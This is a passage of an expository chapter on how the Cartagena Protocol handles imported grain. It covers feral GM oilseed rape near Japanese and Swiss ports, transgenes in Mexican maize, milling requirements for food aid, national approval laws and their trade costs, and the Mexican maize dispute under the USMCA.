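On the most natural reading of Mayr's draft, exporters would have had to wait 270 days before shipping to a silent country. The adopted text has no such wait unless the country has made a declaration, so dropping the rule removed a delay along with the implied consent. The benefit to the silent country was mainly legal, because nobody can claim that it agreed to the maize. That may help if it later passes a law and an exporter objects.

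### What each side gave up

The Like-Minded Group gave up its main demand, AIA for commodities. It also conceded most of what it had offered a year earlier in exchange for that demand, since the Protocol leaves out flour and oil and exempts properly contained laboratory organisms from AIA. In return, commodities stayed within the Protocol's scope, and importing countries can act on a commodity when the science is uncertain. The Protocol also has an article on liability.

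The Miami Group kept commodities out of AIA but had to accept a precautionary paragraph for grain, as well as the one for seed that it had tried to delete. The grain paragraph suggests that negotiators did not fully accept the claim that commodities pose no significant threat. If they had, they would have had little reason to let a country refuse feed maize because it was unsure about harm to biodiversity.

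The EU gave up the idea of leaving commodities to the first meeting of the Parties. It also gave up part of its plan for shipping documents, in which it had proposed that the papers for a grain cargo identify it as containing LMOs and list the relevant ones among those approved in the exporting country. The Miami Group had wanted the document rules to cover only organisms subject to advance informed agreement, which would have excluded grain.

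Negotiators compromised on the phrase "may contain", which an exporter can write without knowing which varieties are in the hold. The concern about mixed cargoes therefore shaped the rules on documents too. The Parties were to settle the detailed requirements within two years of the Protocol's entry into force. Mayr read this wording aloud as a last amendment, and delegations adopted the Protocol at 4:50 a.m.

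## How often grain imported for food or feed ends up growing

The case for exempting commodities from advance informed agreement (AIA) rested on the assumption that grain for food and feed mostly stays out of the environment. Since the negotiations, researchers have looked for plants that might have grown from imported grain, mainly oilseed rape around ports and maize in Mexican villages.

### From a shipload to a flowering plant

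A large bulk carrier might bring 60,000 tonnes of maize, or about 200 billion kernels at 0.3 grams each. American farm advisers often assume 90,000 kernels to a 25.4 kg bushel when they estimate yields, which gives a similar weight of 0.28 grams. Kernels weighing between 0.25 and 0.35 grams would put the cargo between roughly 170 and 240 billion.

If handlers lose one kernel in a million, 200,000 kernels end up on the ground. They weigh 60 kg in total, a loss the port would probably not notice, but a farmer could sow about 2.5 hectares with them at 80,000 kernels per hectare. Oilseed rape seeds weigh only about 4 milligrams each, so a 60 kg spill of rape would contain 15 million seeds.

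A spilled kernel does no harm until several other things happen. It has to germinate, and the seedling has to survive traffic, weeding and frost for long enough to flower. Its pollen may then reach a relative. Finally, the plant or its offspring has to do some damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one spilled kernel in ten germinates and one seedling in a hundred flowers:

200,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 200 flowering plants.

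This figure depends heavily on guesses about the rates of spillage, germination and survival. If each rate were ten times lower, the result would be one plant for every five cargoes. Counting the plants that actually grow around ports avoids these guesses, although a count is little help in estimating the damage those plants do.

### Oilseed rape around Japanese ports

Japan is a good place to study this because its farmers do not grow modified oilseed rape commercially, but its oil mills import more than two million tonnes of rapeseed a year, mostly from Canada. In 2003, the agriculture ministry found modified rape plants at the port of Kashima, east of Tokyo.

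To find out whether Kashima was an exception, Saji, Nakajima and colleagues collected seeds in 2004 from oilseed rape and two relatives, *Brassica rapa* and *Brassica juncea*, at 143 places (*Monitoring the escape of transgenic oilseed rape around Japanese ports and roadsides*, 2005). They grew seedlings in a glasshouse and sprayed them with glyphosate or glufosinate, the two weedkillers that the modified varieties tolerate. They then tested the survivors for the inserted genes and the proteins those genes produce.

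| Where the team looked | Places with oilseed rape | Places with modified seed |
|---|---|---|
| Six ports | 26 | 11 |
| Four roads inland from Kashima | 38 | 11 |
| Riverbanks | 20 | 0 |

Saji and colleagues found modified seed at five of the six ports and along two of the four roads. They thought it most likely came from seed spilled on the way to the oil mills, since Japanese farmers mostly buy their seed from countries that do not grow modified rape. The riverbanks, away from the lorry routes, had none, which supports this explanation. The team described its result as the first published case of feral modified plants (crop plants that grow without anyone sowing them) in a country that had never grown the crop commercially.

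These figures show how widespread the modified seed was, but not how common the modified plants were. Because the team tested seeds, some of the parent plants may have been ordinary rape fertilised by modified pollen. Later plant counts along Route 51, one of the roads from Kashima, give a better idea of how common they were. *A Review of the Unintentional Release of Feral Genetically Modified Rapeseed* (Sohn, Pandian and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers found 2,162 rape plants there in 2005, 4,066 in 2006 and 278 in 2007. Of these, 35, 8 and 5 respectively tolerated a weedkiller, which is less than 2% each year.

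The largest published survey covered 12 ports every spring from 2006 to 2011. The researchers searched within 5 km of each port and counted clusters of plants, treating plants more than 10 m apart as separate clusters. They found 1,029 clusters of oilseed rape, and 414 of them (40%) contained at least one modified plant.

The same ports landed about 13.5 million tonnes of rapeseed in that time. That is about one cluster with modified plants for every 33,000 tonnes, or nearly two for a 60,000-tonne cargo. The estimate is rough because the researchers may have counted the same long-lived cluster in several years and did not look beyond 5 km.

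Individual ports also differed widely from the average. Kobe landed more rapeseed than any other port and had 46 clusters in six years. Hakata landed about a quarter as much and had 232, of which 143 contained modified plants. The researchers put such differences down to how each port moves seed to the factory, whether there is any soil nearby and how often people weed. Good handling may therefore matter more than the amount of seed landed.

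The number of clusters of modified plants rose significantly only around Hakata. Elsewhere, plants seemed to die out within a few years and new spillage replaced them. This weakens the case for extending AIA to grain, because AIA covers only the first movement of an organism, and the presence of spilled rape around a Japanese port depends much more on later shipments.

### Modified plants in a country that bans them

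Modified oilseed rape also grows wild in Switzerland, which neither cultivates it nor allows its import. In *Surveying the occurrence of subspontaneous glyphosate-tolerant genetically engineered Brassica napus* (2012), Schoenenberger and D'Andrea checked just under 80 railway areas and found modified plants in four, one in Lugano and three in Basel. In *Detection of feral GT73 transgenic oilseed rape (Brassica napus) along railway lines* (2014), a second team searched the lines from the Swiss border to two oil mills. According to Sohn and colleagues, the team found 22 modified plants in the southern canton of Ticino and 159 around Basel.

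For *Unexpected Diversity of Feral Genetically Modified Oilseed Rape* (2014), Schulze, Frauenknecht and colleagues returned to the two worst sites about once a month from spring to autumn 2013. In Basel's port on the Rhine, 106 of the 2,291 oilseed rape plants they tested carried genes for glyphosate tolerance, and 22 carried a gene for glufosinate tolerance. At the St. Johann freight station, 64 of 279 plants (23%) tolerated glyphosate.

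The high share at the station is surprising, because grain traffic through it had stopped about four years earlier. The plants had probably been reseeding themselves. Glyphosate is the only weedkiller that Swiss railways may use, and staff regularly spray the tracks with it, which kills ordinary rape and leaves the tolerant plants with less competition. Where spraying keeps killing their competitors, tolerant plants may persist without the fresh seed that the Japanese clusters mostly needed.

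The seed in the port was harder to explain, because companies there told Schulze and colleagues that they had imported no rapeseed in 2012 or 2013, apart from a few hundred kilograms of crushed seed. The team suspected that it had arrived in Canadian wheat. Switzerland bought 247,000 tonnes of that wheat between 2010 and 2012, about a fifth of its wheat imports. Nearly all Canadian rape is modified, and farmers there often grow cereals after it, so stray rape seeds can end up in the wheat harvest.

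Japan's latest survey fits this explanation. In July 2026, the agriculture ministry published *遺伝子組換え植物実態調査結果*, its survey of modified plants for the year to March 2026. Its maps show modified oilseed rape around Otaru, where ships land wheat, and around Tomakomai, where they land maize for feed. The map for Kashima, where ships land rapeseed, shows only ordinary rape and mustard. Kashima had few modified plants in the earlier survey too, with two clusters out of 212.

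If wheat is the source, neither of the Protocol's procedures would have helped much. No country grew modified wheat commercially at the time, so neither the exporter nor the importer had reason to think the cargo contained living modified organisms. Switzerland did not routinely test wheat for them either.

A large grain trade does not always leave modified plants behind. Sohn and colleagues report that researchers tested 1,918 feral oilseed rape plants at nine places near oil mills and harbours along the German stretch of the Rhine and found one that was modified.

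In all these surveys, the researchers knew which inserted genes to test for. *Contamination of imported kernels by unapproved genome-edited varieties* (2023) uses a two-year study of oilseed rape in Austria to illustrate how seeds with unapproved genome edits could spread in the same way. An edit can be a very small change to the plant's own DNA, which is much harder to find unless the developer has disclosed it.

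### Crossing and damage

Feral rape plants cross with one another. In western Japan in 2005, researchers found seedlings that tolerated two weedkillers. No company had sold such a variety there, so two kinds of modified rape had probably crossed. In Basel's port, Schulze and colleagues found the glyphosate-tolerance genes in two of 48 seed samples from ordinary rape plants. One of the two samples came from a plant 200 m from the nearest modified plant they had detected.

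Crosses with other species are rarer. The survey of 12 Japanese ports found no inserted genes in 1,169 clusters of *Brassica juncea* or 184 of *Brassica rapa*, and the Basel team found none in wild relatives. But *Possible Natural Hybrid between Brassica napus and B. rapa* (Aono, Wakiyama and colleagues, 2011) reported a probable weedkiller-tolerant cross in Japan. Researchers in Canada found a single modified hybrid by a road in Vancouver, where trains deliver much of the country's rapeseed. Japan's environmental research institute still looks for such crosses, and its report for the year to March 2025, *令和6年度遺伝子組換え生物による影響監視調査報告書* (NIES, 2025), has a chapter on them.

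Sohn and colleagues found no reports of serious harm from these escapes, but they still recommended monitoring because rape is weedy and crosses easily. *Gene Flow and Hybridization Potential Between GM/NGT Crops and Conventional Varieties*, a 2026 review covering rape and potatoes, notes that the evidence in the 2010s suggested weedkiller-tolerant rape was unlikely to become invasive. The clearest harm so far is a modest amount of extra work for Swiss railway staff, who will have to pull up more weeds by hand if glyphosate-tolerant rape spreads along the tracks.

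This reassurance may not extend to every modified crop. Tolerance of a weedkiller gives a plant little advantage where nobody sprays, but a gene that helped oilseed rape survive drought or insects could benefit it on any roadside. The surveys cannot show how such a plant would fare. Even if it thrived, Article 17 would require the country where it was released to warn other countries only if that country knew the plant was likely to cross the border and do significant harm there.

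### Why spilled maize rarely persists

Maize differs from oilseed rape at nearly every step between the ship and a wild population.

| Step | Oilseed rape | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds in a 60 kg spill | About 15 million | About 200,000 |
| Shedding its own seed | Pods burst and scatter seed | Kernels stay on the cob, inside the husk |
| Waiting in the soil | Seeds can last 4 to 15 years | Kernels mostly sprout or rot within a year |
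| Cold | Plants can survive the winter | Frost kills the plants |
| Relatives to cross with | Several common weeds in many countries | Other maize, and wild relatives in Mexico and Central America |

Because of centuries of breeding, maize depends on people to take the kernels off the cob and sow them. A spilled kernel may well grow into a plant, but that plant is unlikely to leave descendants without help.

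European regulators reach a similar view. In its 2024 *Assessment of genetically modified maize DP910521*, the European Food Safety Authority's expert panel considered a modified maize that would be imported but not grown. It expected only occasional feral plants from spilled grain and judged that they would expose other species very little. The panel reached much the same conclusion about a soybean in its January 2026 *Assessment of genetically modified soybean MON 94313*. These judgements are about Europe, where maize has few relatives to cross with, unlike in Mexico.

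### Maize that people plant

A farmer who sows imported grain overcomes most of the obstacles in the table. The farmer plants the kernels in prepared soil at the right time of year, weeds around the plants and harvests the cobs.

A 20 kg sack of feed maize holds about 67,000 kernels. If a farmer sowed them all and 80% grew, there would be some 53,000 plants. That is more than 250 times the 200 plants in the illustration of spillage from an entire shipload. The farmer may also save some of the harvest as seed for the next year or give some to neighbours. The new gene then persists even if it doesn't benefit the plant, because people sow it again each year.

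This is probably why the argument about imported grain has been fiercest in Mexico, where maize originated. The country has about 60 traditional varieties, or landraces, and several wild relatives that can cross with maize. *Transgenes in Mexican maize* (Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reports that only about a quarter of the maize seed Mexican farmers plant comes from commercial suppliers. Most smallholders use their own seed or get it from other farmers. To protect the landraces, the government stopped field trials and commercial planting of modified maize in 1998.

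In 2001, David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in *Nature* that they had found DNA sequences typical of modified crops in four of six cobs from the Sierra Juárez mountains of Oaxaca. They used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. The method is so sensitive that a trace of stray DNA in a laboratory can produce a false result.

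Quist and Chapela also claimed that the inserted DNA had scattered through the maize genome. Critics replied that the method behind this claim had probably picked up ordinary maize DNA, and in 2002 the editors of *Nature* wrote that the evidence did not justify publishing the paper. But Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues point out that most critics did not dispute the main finding, that the local maize contained modified DNA. Six cobs were too few to show how common the modified DNA was.

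Ortiz-García and colleagues (2005) did a much larger survey. They tested more than 150,000 seeds collected in 2003 and 2004 from 125 fields in 18 localities of Oaxaca, and found no modified DNA. They concluded that it was absent from those fields or extremely rare.

Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues then tested samples from the same region and found modified DNA in three of 23 localities sampled in 2001. They found none in nine localities sampled in 2002, but found it again in 2004 when they returned to two of the places that had tested positive.

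These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the genes may be concentrated in a few families' fields. Suppose that 3 in 23 localities really contained modified maize and that Ortiz-García and colleagues had picked their 18 at random. If their tests always found the gene where it was present, the chance of missing it everywhere would be

(20 ÷ 23)¹⁸ ≈ 0.08

or 8%. If sampling about seven fields per locality would have caught the gene only half the time, the chance rises to about 30%. The gene may also have become rarer after 2001. So the large negative survey is good evidence that modified maize was uncommon in Oaxaca, but weaker evidence that it was absent.

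In *Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited*, a study of two farming communities that manage seed differently, Agapito‐Tenfen, Lopez and colleagues (2017) attribute some of the conflicting results to the lack of a common laboratory test for landraces.

A more recent study, *Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use* (2023), compared test results with a survey of 906 small producers in Mexico City, Oaxaca and Chiapas. The tests found modified DNA in all three places. In Oaxaca, it was associated with farmers who sold seed, and in Chiapas with the use of farm machinery. The highest proportions of positive samples in Chiapas came from districts on the Guatemalan border and from one where people multiply improved seed. These are correlations and do not establish causes, but they suggest that trade in seed matters.

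None of this shows that a particular cargo of American feed maize was the source. A farmer could have planted imported grain from a village shop, or a relative could have brought seed home from the United States, and the DNA would look the same. The difference matters to the importing country because it can act on grain at the port, but a few kilograms of seed in someone's luggage are much harder to stop.

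### Milling before distribution

Milled maize is no longer a living modified organism and cannot grow, so a country that requires milling at the port does not have to guess what buyers will do with the grain.

The best-known proposal to do this came from the Commission for Environmental Cooperation (CEC), which Canada, Mexico and the United States set up alongside their free trade agreement. Its report, *Maize and Biodiversity* (2004), drew on advice from a panel of scientists. According to *Nafta Scientists Call for Safeguards On Biocorn* (Kilman and Luhnow, 2004), the panel recommended labelling American shipments that might contain modified maize and milling all of that maize. Lim and Chee (2004), of the campaign group Third World Network, wrote that the maize was to be milled as soon as it entered Mexico.

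The American government objected to the panel's report on the day it was published. In a joint statement, *U.S. Calls NAFTA Environmental Report “Flawed, Unscientific”* (2004), the U.S. Trade Representative's office and the Environmental Protection Agency complained that the panel's own scientific findings contradicted its key recommendations. They also noted that the panel had done no economic analysis and, according to the environmental news service ENN, that many recommendations rested solely on "sociocultural considerations".

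The complaint about costs is fair, because without an estimate a government cannot tell whether milling is worth the money. But we know without an economic study that milled maize won't sprout. The main disagreement was over how much it matters if modified genes enter Mexican landraces, which people may value for reasons that have little to do with ecological damage.

Kilman and Luhnow expected the safeguards to make business with Mexico more expensive for American companies, though how much more would depend on the buyer. A feed mill grinds maize anyway, so the extra cost would come mainly from grinding it earlier and in a different place. A port mill that could grind 1,000 tonnes a day would need two months for a 60,000-tonne cargo, and grain not yet milled would have to wait in a silo or on the ship. Ground maize also spoils sooner than whole kernels because milling exposes the oil to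 air. Households that make tortillas traditionally, by cooking whole kernels with lime, could not use it. Mexico did not have to follow the panel's advice. It later restricted modified maize under its own law and fought a trade dispute over the restrictions.

### Food aid in southern Africa

In 2002, when drought and other problems had left southern Africa short of maize, several African governments insisted that donated maize be milled. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that more than 15.3 million people in six countries were at risk of famine. The United States was the main donor, and its maize could contain modified varieties. The Cartagena Protocol had not yet entered into force, so the governments had to decide without it.

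According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, Malawi, Lesotho, Mozambique and Zimbabwe accepted modified maize on condition that it was milled first, so that it could not sprout. Swaziland did not object to the aid, and Zambia refused it. Zerbe (2004), in *Feeding the Famine*, writes that Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe, along with Zambia, rejected American aid in October 2002. The accounts may differ because a government that refused whole kernels but accepted flour could be described as either accepting or rejecting the aid.

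When Zambia refused genetically modified maize as food aid, the World Food Program estimated that 2.4 million Zambians faced starvation, according to The Western Producer's *Zambia refuses GM aid* (2002). Milling the maize would not have fully satisfied the government, which wanted proof that it was safe to eat as well as safe for the environment.

For the other governments, milling was a reasonable way to accept the food and protect their farmers' seed, but it slowed the relief effort. The agencies had to find mills, get the grain to them and then distribute meal, which does not keep as long as whole grain. According to GAO, poor transport and storage were already delaying deliveries in the region. GAO concluded that Zambia's refusal and its neighbours' milling requirements had compromised the flow of aid. The World Food Program had appealed for $507 million to buy one million tonnes of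 food, and unless donors gave more, any money spent on milling left less for maize.

Malawi wanted the maize milled but had said publicly that it would not hold up distribution if milling proved impossible, according to a US Agency for International Development paper of 3 January 2003 reported by SADOCC (2003), an Austrian documentation centre on southern Africa. Any family that received whole kernels as a result could have kept a few to sow.

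## How national approval laws change the lighter procedure

For most imports of modified grain, which involve no famine or emergency, a seed company applies for permission well before the grain is shipped, and officials review its file. Article 11(4) leaves the decision to each Party's own law, so the procedure for a feed maize can take longer than the 270 days the Protocol allows for seed, or may not exist.

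### What importing countries ask for

In the European Union, the company applies under Regulation 1829/2003 on modified food and feed, and can ask to import and process the maize without asking to sell it as seed. Its file describes the inserted DNA, compares the crop's composition with that of ordinary maize, and includes a method for detecting the modification. Since 2013, EU rules have also required a 90-day feeding study, normally in rats, for each new single modification.

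The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then has six months to give an opinion, but this period is paused whenever it asks the company for more data. The European Commission has another three months to draft a decision, and the member states then vote on it. They almost never reach the majority needed to accept or reject the draft, so the Commission usually decides by itself. An authorisation lasts ten years.

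Because whole maize is alive, the company must also submit an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan. EFSA considers spilled kernels and whether bacteria in an animal's gut or manure could pick up the new gene. It assesses the effects of growing the maize in European fields only if the company asks to sell seed.

Japan may require three approvals for the same modified maize, covering food, feed and the environment. The environmental approval comes under the Cartagena Act, the 2003 law that implements the Protocol. The Act separates Type 1 uses, which have no measures to prevent spread into the environment, from Type 2 uses, which do. Carrying whole maize from a port to a mill in ordinary lorries is therefore Type 1, like sowing it. Officials ask whether the plant could outcompete wild plants, produce harmful substances or cross with wild relatives.

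A Japanese Type 1 approval often covers eating, feeding, growing, processing, storage and transport together. The government has approved the cultivation of many food crops that no Japanese farmer grows commercially. For years it also required a small field trial in Japan, even for crops that companies meant only to import. In 2014 the agriculture ministry began to waive the trial for maize with familiar traits. The waiver makes sense because maize has no wild relatives in Japan and rarely survives there without a farmer.

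China issues a safety certificate for modified crops imported as raw material for processing. Under regulations from 2001, the foreign company must show that the exporting country already allows the crop to be used and sold. Chinese institutions have also repeated some of the safety tests, including environmental ones. The regulations give the agriculture ministry 270 days to decide, as the Protocol does, but the whole process has often taken years. In a trade agreement with the United States in January 2020, China promised that approval would take no more than 24 months on average for products used as feed or for processing.

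The Philippines comes closest to the Protocol's split. It issues one kind of permit for direct use as food, feed or for processing and another for commercial planting. Golden Rice, which is modified to contain a source of vitamin A, got its direct-use permit in December 2019 and its planting permit in July 2021. The Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit in April 2024. Rules from 2016 involved the environment and health departments in assessing applications, including those for direct use, and a backlog followed. The government simplified the rules in 2021.

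Vietnam's procedure is very light. Under a 2010 decree, it can accept a modified crop as food or feed if at least five developed countries have approved it for that use. This saves its few specialists a lot of work, but it means relying on assessments made for other countries' environments and diets.

#### Kenya

Kenya's Biosafety Act of 2009 requires written approval from the National Biosafety Authority before anyone imports a modified organism, and the authority has roughly 90 to 150 days to decide. This is one of the faster timetables for applicants, but it mattered little for food because the cabinet banned all imports of modified food from November 2012 to October 2022. In March 2025, the Court of Appeal suspended imports and cultivation again while it considered a challenge to the lifting of the ban.

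In December 2019, while Kenya had a ban on importing modified food, its cabinet approved commercial planting of modified, insect-resistant cotton. Allowing planting but not food imports is the reverse of what one would expect from the Protocol. Cotton isn't mainly a food crop, but the case shows that a government may worry more about people eating modified crops than about the crops spreading, and Article 11 does not prevent it from acting on that concern.

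#### The systems compared

In the table, a company wants to sell a new modified maize for feed and has no plan to sell seed. The last row covers a Party with no law on grain. Chad, which had posted no such law in the Clearing-House by June 2026, is assumed to be one.

| Importer | Approval before the first cargo | Environmental risk of unplanted grain | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | One authorisation for food and feed | Assessed, mainly for spillage | Nine months on paper before the vote, not counting stopped clocks; usually years |
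| Japan | Separate food, feed and environmental approvals | Assessed, often together with growing | The food safety assessors aim for a year, not counting the company's replies |
| China | Safety certificate, after approval in the exporting country | Assessed, with some tests in China | 270 days on paper; often years |
| Philippines | Direct-use permit | Assessed, with the environment department involved since 2016 | Months on paper; longer during the backlog |
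| Kenya | Written approval from the biosafety authority | Assessed | About three to five months on paper, apart from bans |
| Party with no law | None | Not assessed | No wait |

The five Parties with working systems all assess environmental risk even for maize that nobody intends to plant, because they don't assume it will stay out of the environment. Intended use does narrow the assessment, most clearly in the EU, where assessors can concentrate on a few plants growing from spilled grain rather than a million hectares of crops.

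### When the exporter approves first

Companies get these approvals at different times. *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) found that EU approvals between 1996 and 2015 took an average of 1,763 days, or nearly five years. If Brazil approved a maize on 3 May 2027 and the company applied to the EU on the same day, an average wait would end in late February 2032, by which time Brazilian farmers could have harvested the maize several times.

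The same study gives a longer average for the United States, 2,467 days for 1998 to 2015. The American count starts with field trials and the European one with the application for approval, so subtracting one average from the other does not give the actual gap. That gap depends on when the company applies in each place.

A gap would matter little if traders could keep the new maize apart. In practice, some of it gets into other cargoes through shared harvesters, lorries and silos. If the importing country accepts no trace of an unapproved variety, the fate of a ship can depend on which kernels the inspector happens to pick. Suppose one kernel in 10,000 is of the unapproved maize, and the test always detects a single one in the sample. With a sample of 3,000 kernels, the chance of finding it is

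1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. With 10,000 kernels it is 63%. Two ships with identical cargoes could easily get different answers.

The EU faced this problem in 2009, when its ports turned away American soybeans containing traces of modified maize it had not approved. Since 2011 it has allowed up to 0.1% of certain unapproved varieties in feed, provided, among other things, that an application is pending or an old authorisation has expired. The allowance does not cover food. Traders can plan for a fixed limit, but in a cargo of 200 billion kernels, 0.1% is still 200 million living kernels, a large number if spillage is a concern.

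#### What the delays cost

The most expensive case concerned Agrisure Viptera, an insect-resistant maize sold in the United States by the Swiss company Syngenta. American regulators cleared it for planting in April 2010, and farmers grew it from 2011. Syngenta applied for Chinese import approval in 2010, but China had still not decided when its inspectors began rejecting American cargoes in November 2013. China turned away more than a million tonnes before approving the maize in December 2014. American farmers sued Syngenta, arguing that it had sold the seed too early and that losing the Chinese market had lowered maize prices for all growers. The company denied liability but settled for $1.51 billion.

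The settlement is a poor measure of the damage, since a company may settle to avoid the risk of losing more. The American grain traders' association estimated losses of up to $2.9 billion, but its members stood to benefit from a high figure. Maize prices were also falling at the time because of very large harvests.

In 1998, American regulators approved StarLink maize for animal feed and industrial use but not for people, because its insecticidal protein might cause allergies. Two years later, it turned up in taco shells. In *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare*, the independent economists Carter and Smith (2007) calculated that the contamination cut American maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year, although farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of the maize area. Differences between countries' approvals can have the same effect, because a small amount of grain without the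 right approval lowers the price of the rest. The case also shows the risk of approving a crop for only some of its uses when handlers store everything together.

For a widely grown crop, applying for approval costs far less than the possible loss of a large market. Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007), in *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops*, used company data to estimate that getting an insect-resistant maize through the regulators cost about $7 million to $15 million. A later survey for the seed industry gave about $35 million.

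Some developers therefore wait for importing countries to approve a crop before launching it fully. American regulators cleared Dow's weedkiller-tolerant Enlist E3 soybean in 2014, but its full commercial launch came only in 2019, after China approved imports. Argentina went further in 2020, when it approved a drought-tolerant wheat called HB4 for growing on condition that Brazil, the main buyer of its wheat, accepted it. Brazil accepted the flour in November 2021, and Argentina lifted the condition the next year.

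In these cases, an importer's approval law affected what farmers planted in another country, which goes well beyond anything in Article 11. Only large buyers have this kind of influence, because a company is unlikely to delay selling a new soybean variety while it waits for a reply from a small buyer such as Chad.

None of these figures includes what an importing country gains from waiting. The country may learn from several harvests elsewhere, and a problem may appear before the grain arrives. This gain is hard to value in money, and it is probably small if the file simply sits in a queue. A country that uses the time to test the maize under its own conditions has a better case for waiting.

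### Trade law and the Mexican maize dispute

Trade agreements limit how long a government may take to decide on a product and what reasons it may give for its decision. In 2006, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on complaints by the United States, Canada and Argentina about the EU's slow approvals. It found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications it examined. The EU had asked the panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account, but the panel held that it did not have to, because some WTO members, including the three complainants, were not bound by the Protocol.

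Mexico's later dispute with the United States was about the reasons for its restrictions rather than delay. Its decree of 13 February 2023 immediately banned modified maize in dough and tortillas. It also told government bodies to gradually replace modified maize in animal feed and industrially processed food. The United States challenged both measures under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA).

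Mexico argued that its people eat much more maize than Americans do, and often in less processed forms, so foreign safety assessments might underestimate the risk. It also argued that modified genes threatened its traditional varieties and the communities that grow them. The first argument is a reasonable one for a risk assessor to consider, because a person who eats tortillas at every meal takes in more of any new protein than someone who eats maize now and then.

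In its report of 20 December 2024, the panel nevertheless found for the United States on all seven claims. It mainly objected that Mexico had not based the measures on the kind of risk assessment the agreement requires. A collection of studies that raised concerns was not enough. The panel accepted that Mexico was acting on genuine concerns and suggested that it pursue them through a proper assessment.

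The USMCA need not contradict the Protocol's precautionary paragraph for commodities. It also allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, but a government that uses them has to look for the missing evidence and complete an assessment within a reasonable time. So a Party bound by such an agreement has less freedom under Article 11 than the Protocol's words suggest. It can refuse a modified maize because of uncertainty, but it should be able to show that an assessor has examined what is uncertain.

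The decree was also poorly suited to protecting traditional varieties. It restricted modified maize in tortillas, which cannot sprout, but left open the much larger trade in whole kernels of feed maize, which can, until substitutes were found. A rule on milling or on the sale of whole kernels in villages would have addressed the problem more directly, although Mexico would still have had to justify it.

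On 5 February 2025, Mexico withdrew the measures it had failed to defend. The following month it amended Article 4 of its constitution. Maize grown in Mexico must now be free of genetic modification made with techniques that overcome natural barriers to reproduction, such as the insertion of foreign genes. Any other use of modified maize must be evaluated under Mexican law to keep it free of threats to biosafety, health and the country's biocultural heritage.

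Mexico therefore ended up banning the planting of modified maize while evaluating it for eating, a much sharper split than the Protocol's. The United States had not challenged the planting restrictions and had little commercial reason to, since the maize trade consists almost entirely of grain for feed and processing, so the panel never had to decide whether a planting ban needs the same kind of risk assessment. Mexico might have a stronger case for such a ban because the crop's wild relatives grow in its territory.

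The constitutional ban may not stop farmers from planting imported kernels. A farmer who sows modified feed maize from a shop now breaks a constitutional rule, but may not know the maize is modified, and an inspector is unlikely to be in the field.

### What the Protocol's reviews say about laws and capacity

According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* (2020), 55% of the Parties counted had fully taken the measures needed to carry out the Protocol, and another 38% had done so in part. The share with full measures was 30% in Africa and 8% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

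About 83% of Parties reported rules for handling requests to import commodity LMOs, up 13 percentage points from the baseline. Fewer reported rules for laboratory organisms or organisms for release. Only 19 Parties had received a notification about an organism for release, and 15 had made a decision on one. Countries seem to have built their systems around their actual trade, which is largely in food and feed.

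A rule on paper needs people to apply it. Almost all the Parties had permanent biosafety staff, but only about half said they had enough. Laboratories were in a better position than ports:

| What Parties reported in the 2020 review | Share |
|---|---|
| Laboratory staff trained to detect LMOs | 96% |
| Reliable access to a laboratory | 87% |
| At least one laboratory certified for detecting LMOs | 68% |
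| Customs officers trained to detect LMOs | 59% |

These shares are probably higher than they would be for all Parties. The CBD included only Parties that had sent a national report by 15 January 2020 and had given comparable answers in the earlier round, and a government with no biosafety office is less likely to fill in a long questionnaire twice. The newer reports support this, since only 43% of the Parties that answered had all the necessary measures in place, down from 55%. More Parties answered the second time, so the drop does not show that countries repealed their laws.

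According to the CBD, the Parties' decision on the 2020 review welcomed the progress in setting up working administrations. The review's figure of 55% is less encouraging, since the Protocol had been in force for nearly 17 years when the Secretariat published that figure.

#### Preparing for Yerevan

Governments discussed the fifth review in Nairobi in August 2026, two months before the Parties met in Yerevan, Armenia. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) records their statements. Malawi, speaking for the African countries, regretted that several Parties still had only draft measures or none. Vanuatu, speaking for the Pacific island states, said almost three-quarters of the Parties had insufficient national resources for biosafety, or none. Peru said 80% lacked the capacity to identify modified organisms and materials.

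Peru's figure is hard to reconcile with the 2020 review, in which most Parties reported trained laboratory staff, but the two may measure different things. A laboratory can have trained staff and still lack the reference material for a maize variety that came onto the market last year, a shortage that the Nairobi text specifically mentions. For a country that imports mixed grain, the availability of reference material is the more relevant measure, because the newest varieties are the ones it is least likely to have approved.

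The Nairobi meeting recommended that the Parties in Yerevan note "with concern" the gaps in risk assessment and detection. It also recommended support for laboratories and for countries with "porous borders", regional networks of risk assessors, and closer work between biosafety offices and customs. Working more closely with customs would cost relatively little, and a permit rule for feed maize is of limited use if customs officers don't know about it.

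Delegates could not agree on funding for biosafety. Malawi called a provision on dedicated funding critical, while Norway and the EU wanted more discussion, and Japan wanted brackets around the reference to "direct" funding. At the EU's request, the whole paragraph went to Yerevan in brackets. The dispute came at a bad time for poorer countries. The Global Environment Facility, which supports environmental projects in developing countries, is the main fund for this work. An Indigenous peoples' forum noted in Nairobi that donors had pledged $3.9 billion for its next period, a quarter less than the $5.2 billion pledged for the last one.

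Risk assessment was also unsettled before Yerevan. The campaign group Third World Network reported that a 2025 scientific meeting, whose topics included the risk assessment of LMOs, ended without agreement on many issues. The group wanted more guidance, arguing that existing methods mostly suit land crops and that the new documents are voluntary. The case for more guidance is weaker for feed maize, a land crop that existing methods suit, than for live modified fish or algae sold as food.

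#### The October 2026 meeting

The Yerevan conference adopted about 50 decisions, including those on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of LMOs. Neither Down To Earth nor allAfrica's *Nations Chart 'Yerevan Pathway' to Speed Up Action for Nature* gives the wording of the decisions on the Protocol or reports how the argument about direct funding ended. The Nairobi recommendations are therefore evidence of what governments proposed for biosafety but not of what they adopted.

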